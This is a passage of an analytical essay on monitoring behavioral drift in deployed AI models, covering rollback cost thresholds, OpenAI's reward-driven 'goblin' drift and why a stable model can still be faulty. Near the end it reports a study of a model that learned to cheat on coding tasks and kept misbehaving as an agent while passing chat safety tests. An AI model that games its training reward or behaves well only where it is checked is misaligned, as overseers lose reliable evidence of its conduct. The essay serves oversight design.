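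A further objection is that a standard of "unusual" doesn't give engineers and customers fair notice of what the company will not accept, as a written rule does. The newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common in AI development, that it can be very hard to say what is off about them, and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. If managers could withdraw any version that seemed strange, a release's survival might depend on who was on duty.

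A company can answer much of this by publishing which behaviors it measures, how large a change counts and who decides. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* defines a behavioral shift as a change larger than a threshold that depends on the measure and the application, and uses 10 percentage points in one example. The EU's medical device regulation similarly requires manufacturers to specify their statistical method and observation period in a surveillance plan.

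Notice also matters less when the response is an investigation, because asking an engineer to explain a rise in refusals doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct. The objection still applies to rollbacks, because a business that has built software around the new version could lose it overnight over a statistic it has never seen.

Automatic rollbacks would also create bad incentives. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A product team that expects any alarm to roll back its release has a reason to argue for wide limits or to split one large change into several small ones. It has less reason to do either if an alarm leads only to half a day of questions.

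### Writing a new rule for each drift

Perhaps a company could write a rule against each drift it discovers and eventually do without a separate drift signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a good test of this idea because the drift it describes was harmless and broke no rule.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

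The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI traced them to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per reply about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. During training, a reward meant to encourage this playful style had favored replies with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt.

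OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it also tended to mention goblins. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

That instruction was a sensible patch for one product, but it did not change the reward. A rule that named only goblins and gremlins would also have missed the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that OpenAI found when it looked further. And it would have forbidden acceptable replies, since one goblin in a metaphor is unobjectionable and only the rate was odd. A company could write a rule about the rate, but it would then need a baseline and limits, and the rule would in effect be a drift monitor.

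Somebody also has to notice a drift before anyone can write a rule against it. In this case, users and one researcher noticed it. A general monitor could have compared how often each word appeared before and after the launch, but with so many words it would have needed strict thresholds to avoid too many false alarms.

New rules are still useful once a company knows what to look for. A checker can catch a single reply that breaks the pharmacy chain's rule about overdoses, without a baseline to compare it with. But a long list of instructions can do damage too. Even a single line in a prompt, Anthropic's limit on reply length, made Claude worse at coding.

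Rolling back GPT-5.1 for mentioning goblins too often would have been absurd, but a fuller investigation in November might have found the faulty reward before GPT-5.5 began training. A badly designed reward can also encourage worse behavior, so the cause was worth investigating even though the symptom was harmless.

### When an immediate rollback pays

In an invented example, a harmful change would cost $1,000,000 a day, an investigation takes two days, and a rollback costs $60,000 and fully removes the harm. Let p be the chance that the change is harmful. Rolling back now, without waiting for the investigation, prevents two days of possible harm, so it is worthwhile if

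p × 2 × $1,000,000 > $60,000

or p > 3%. The exact threshold is slightly lower, at 2.9%, because a company that finds harm after two days has to pay for the rollback anyway.

Even with such a low threshold, p may be too small to justify automatic rollbacks, because it is the share of alarms that are real multiplied by the share of real changes that are harmful. In the earlier example of 200 Shewhart charts, 4% of alarms were real, or 64% if the company retested each alarm the same day. Nobody knows what share of real changes is harmful, so the table includes three possible values.

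| Share of real changes that are harmful | Chance of harm without a retest | Chance of harm after a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 32% |

Rolling back is worthwhile only in the bottom two rows, and only after a retest confirms the alarm. At 10%, rolling back after all 205 alarms a year would cost $12.3 million and prevent $1.6 million of harm. Rolling back after only the 12 or 13 alarms that a retest confirms would cost about $750,000 and prevent nearly as much harm.

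A company can learn what share of changes are harmful only by investigating them. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift. One effect is that a company that rolls back after every alarm, without studying the version it withdrew, never finds out how many of its rollbacks were necessary.

The calculation also assumes that the old version was harmless. Let q be the chance that a rollback would bring back an equally harmful fault that the update had fixed. The condition then becomes p − q > 3%. If p is 6.4% and q is 4%, the company should investigate first. If updates fix harms as often as they cause them, an alarm that doesn't indicate which has happened never justifies an immediate rollback on these figures, however large the harm. It therefore matters a great deal whether the monitor's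 measure clearly shows if behavior has improved or worsened.

The $60,000 cost of a mistaken rollback is realistic only if the company can easily restore the new version afterward. If business customers have already adapted their software to the new version and the rollback would cost $600,000, the threshold rises to 30%. A quicker investigation also raises the threshold, because a rollback would prevent less harm while the investigation runs. With the original costs and a half-day investigation, the threshold is 12%.

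Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner. *RADE* recommends leaving severe harms out of the calculation if they have no defensible monetary value. For each of these, the operator sets a maximum acceptable probability and rules out any system that exceeds it, however much money the system saves. These limits should hold for every affected group, not just on average. For harms that do have a defensible monetary value, the operator should count the damage to everyone affected, because a threshold based only on its own losses would understate harm to users. *RADE* also advises against letting the operator set these figures alone.

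The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of medical conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines, and gives reports of them special attention whatever the statistics show. A developer could keep a similar list of model behaviors, such as how a model replies to someone who has taken an overdose. If a retest confirmed that one of these behaviors had worsened, the developer could restrict that function immediately, without waiting for proof that anyone had been hurt.

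Even when an immediate rollback has a lower expected cost than a two-day investigation, a company should usually read some of the changed replies first. Suppose an engineer spends an hour reading them and can recognize half of the harmless changes as harmless. With p at 6.4%, the hour's delay costs about $2,700 in expected harm and saves about $28,000 in unnecessary rollbacks. The hour would remain worthwhile until the engineer mistook almost one in five harmful changes for harmless, leaving the two-day investigation to find them. If the new version is still rolling out, the company can pause the rollout while the engineer reads.

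### Why a stable model can still be harmful

A drift monitor can't detect a fault that was there from the start. The reason is the same subtraction that makes Kaplan's method tolerant of a flawed judge. If the model's true rates of bad answers before and after a change are r₁ and r₂, and the judge always adds the same error b, the measured difference is

(r₂ + b) − (r₁ + b) = r₂ − r₁

The judge's error cancels out, but the difference doesn't show whether r₁ was acceptable. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 20 replies about overdoses on its first day, and still does a year later, the difference is zero and the chart shows no drift. This is the stable but unacceptable model in the four-way table near the start.

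The doctor Harold Shipman, for example, was killing patients as early as 1975, so a chart that compared him only with his own record would probably have included murders in its baseline.

A monitor can also miss a fault that appears only in situations it doesn't test. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. After safety training on chat-style prompts, its answers in chat tests looked fine, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that used only chat questions to record its baseline after that training would have started with good scores and might have kept getting them indefinitely.

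To find such faults, a company has to test the model against an outside standard, compare it with other models and take complaints seriously even when monitoring raises no alarms. The risk provision in Article 82 of the AI Act applies to these systems too, because an authority doesn't need to show that anything has changed. A year without alarms means at most that the monitored behavior is about as good or bad as it was when the company recorded its baseline.
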